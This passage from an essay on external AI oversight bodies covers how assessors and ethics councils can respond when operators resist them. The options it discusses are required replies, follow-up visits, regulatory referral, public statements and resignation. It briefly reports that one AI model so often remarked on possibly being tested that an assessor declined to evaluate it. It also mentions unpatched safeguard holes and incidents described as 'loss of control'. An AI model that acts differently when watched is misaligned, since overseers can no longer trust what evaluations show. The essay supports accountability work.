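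The paragraph contains no accusation against the department, which may have a good reason for refusing. The last sentence is there because operators quote reports. It should also appear in the summary, where a press officer can't plausibly overlook it.

An assessor can reasonably decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without many more experiments.

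Apollo may soon have to do something similar at OpenAI. In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assessment's whole scope as part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) cites a memo by the nonprofit Nightingale, which predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo could at least explain why, since OpenAI agreed that it could publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

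### What can follow a finding

| Step | When it is worth using | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required reply | After every finding | The operator may promise a repair and not make it |
| Follow-up visit | When the operator claims a repair, or when people who talked may face reprisals | It takes nearly as much work as the first visit |
| Referral to a regulator | When the law may have been broken, or when only legal force will produce the evidence | The operator may end the body's access |
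| Public statement | When private pressure has failed and publicity is likely to help those affected | It makes later private talks harder |
| Resignation | When the body's presence misleads people more than its work helps them | Members can use it only once |

An oversight body should first ask for a reply, because this takes little effort and the reply sometimes shows that the body was wrong. But a reply can't show that a repair worked. For example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published.

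A follow-up visit should use fresh cases, since an operator can correct the files the observer has already seen. It also needs a large enough sample. If the reviewers of the benefits department returned after a repair and found 18 wrongful refusals in 300 files instead of 24, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Referral makes sense when a question is beyond the body's powers, as when OpenAI kept other incidents out of the Hugging Face investigation. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The court has not yet tested that claim, but the state can demand internal records that an invited assessor cannot. The body should agree with the operator at the start on which findings it will refer, and should get the consent of anyone whose account it passes on.

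A public statement needs enough detail for readers to judge it. In the December dispute, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer and that Apollo could request more. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could hardly tell who was right. A dated list of requests and answers would have been harder to dismiss. Warning the operator a week or two before publication is also sensible, because operators sometimes then approve requests they had refused.

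Resignation has the most effect when several members leave together, explain why, and go before the operator has acted, as most of Axon's ethics board did. When a single member leaves quietly, the main effect is to open a seat for someone more agreeable.

### Staying on without effect

An oversight body can do careful work for years and still leave people worse informed than if it didn't exist. The operator cites it whenever someone complains, and journalists and members of parliament assume that somebody competent is looking into the matter and turn to other things. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Such evaluations can also do harm, because a company with an ineffective assessor looks safer than one with none.

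The members are badly placed to notice this because they have friendly meetings, win small changes, and can each honestly believe that things would be worse without them. They should therefore answer these questions in writing once a year. Did the operator give up anything significant because of our advice? Would we have found out if the system had got worse? Has the operator cited us in support of something we never examined?

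An oversight body has the strongest reason to stay when people depend on it for more than oversight. The ICRC also brings detainees soap, medicine and messages from their families, and they would lose these if it left. An ethics council provides only advice, so if it leaves an operator that ignores the advice, the operator loses only the appearance of being supervised. But a council should probably stay, even if the operator is rude to it, when it learns things nobody else can and passes them to someone able to act.

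An oversight body can more easily leave for the right reasons if it wrote them down when it was founded. A council might decide to make a public statement if the operator twice refuses access it needs or leaves a serious finding unanswered for six months, and to withdraw if nothing has changed six months after that. Such a rule makes it harder for the operator to blame a departure on personal quarrels. It also gives the operator's staff an argument to use with their managers before the deadline. A council that withdraws should publish its unanswered requests so that any successor can start with them.
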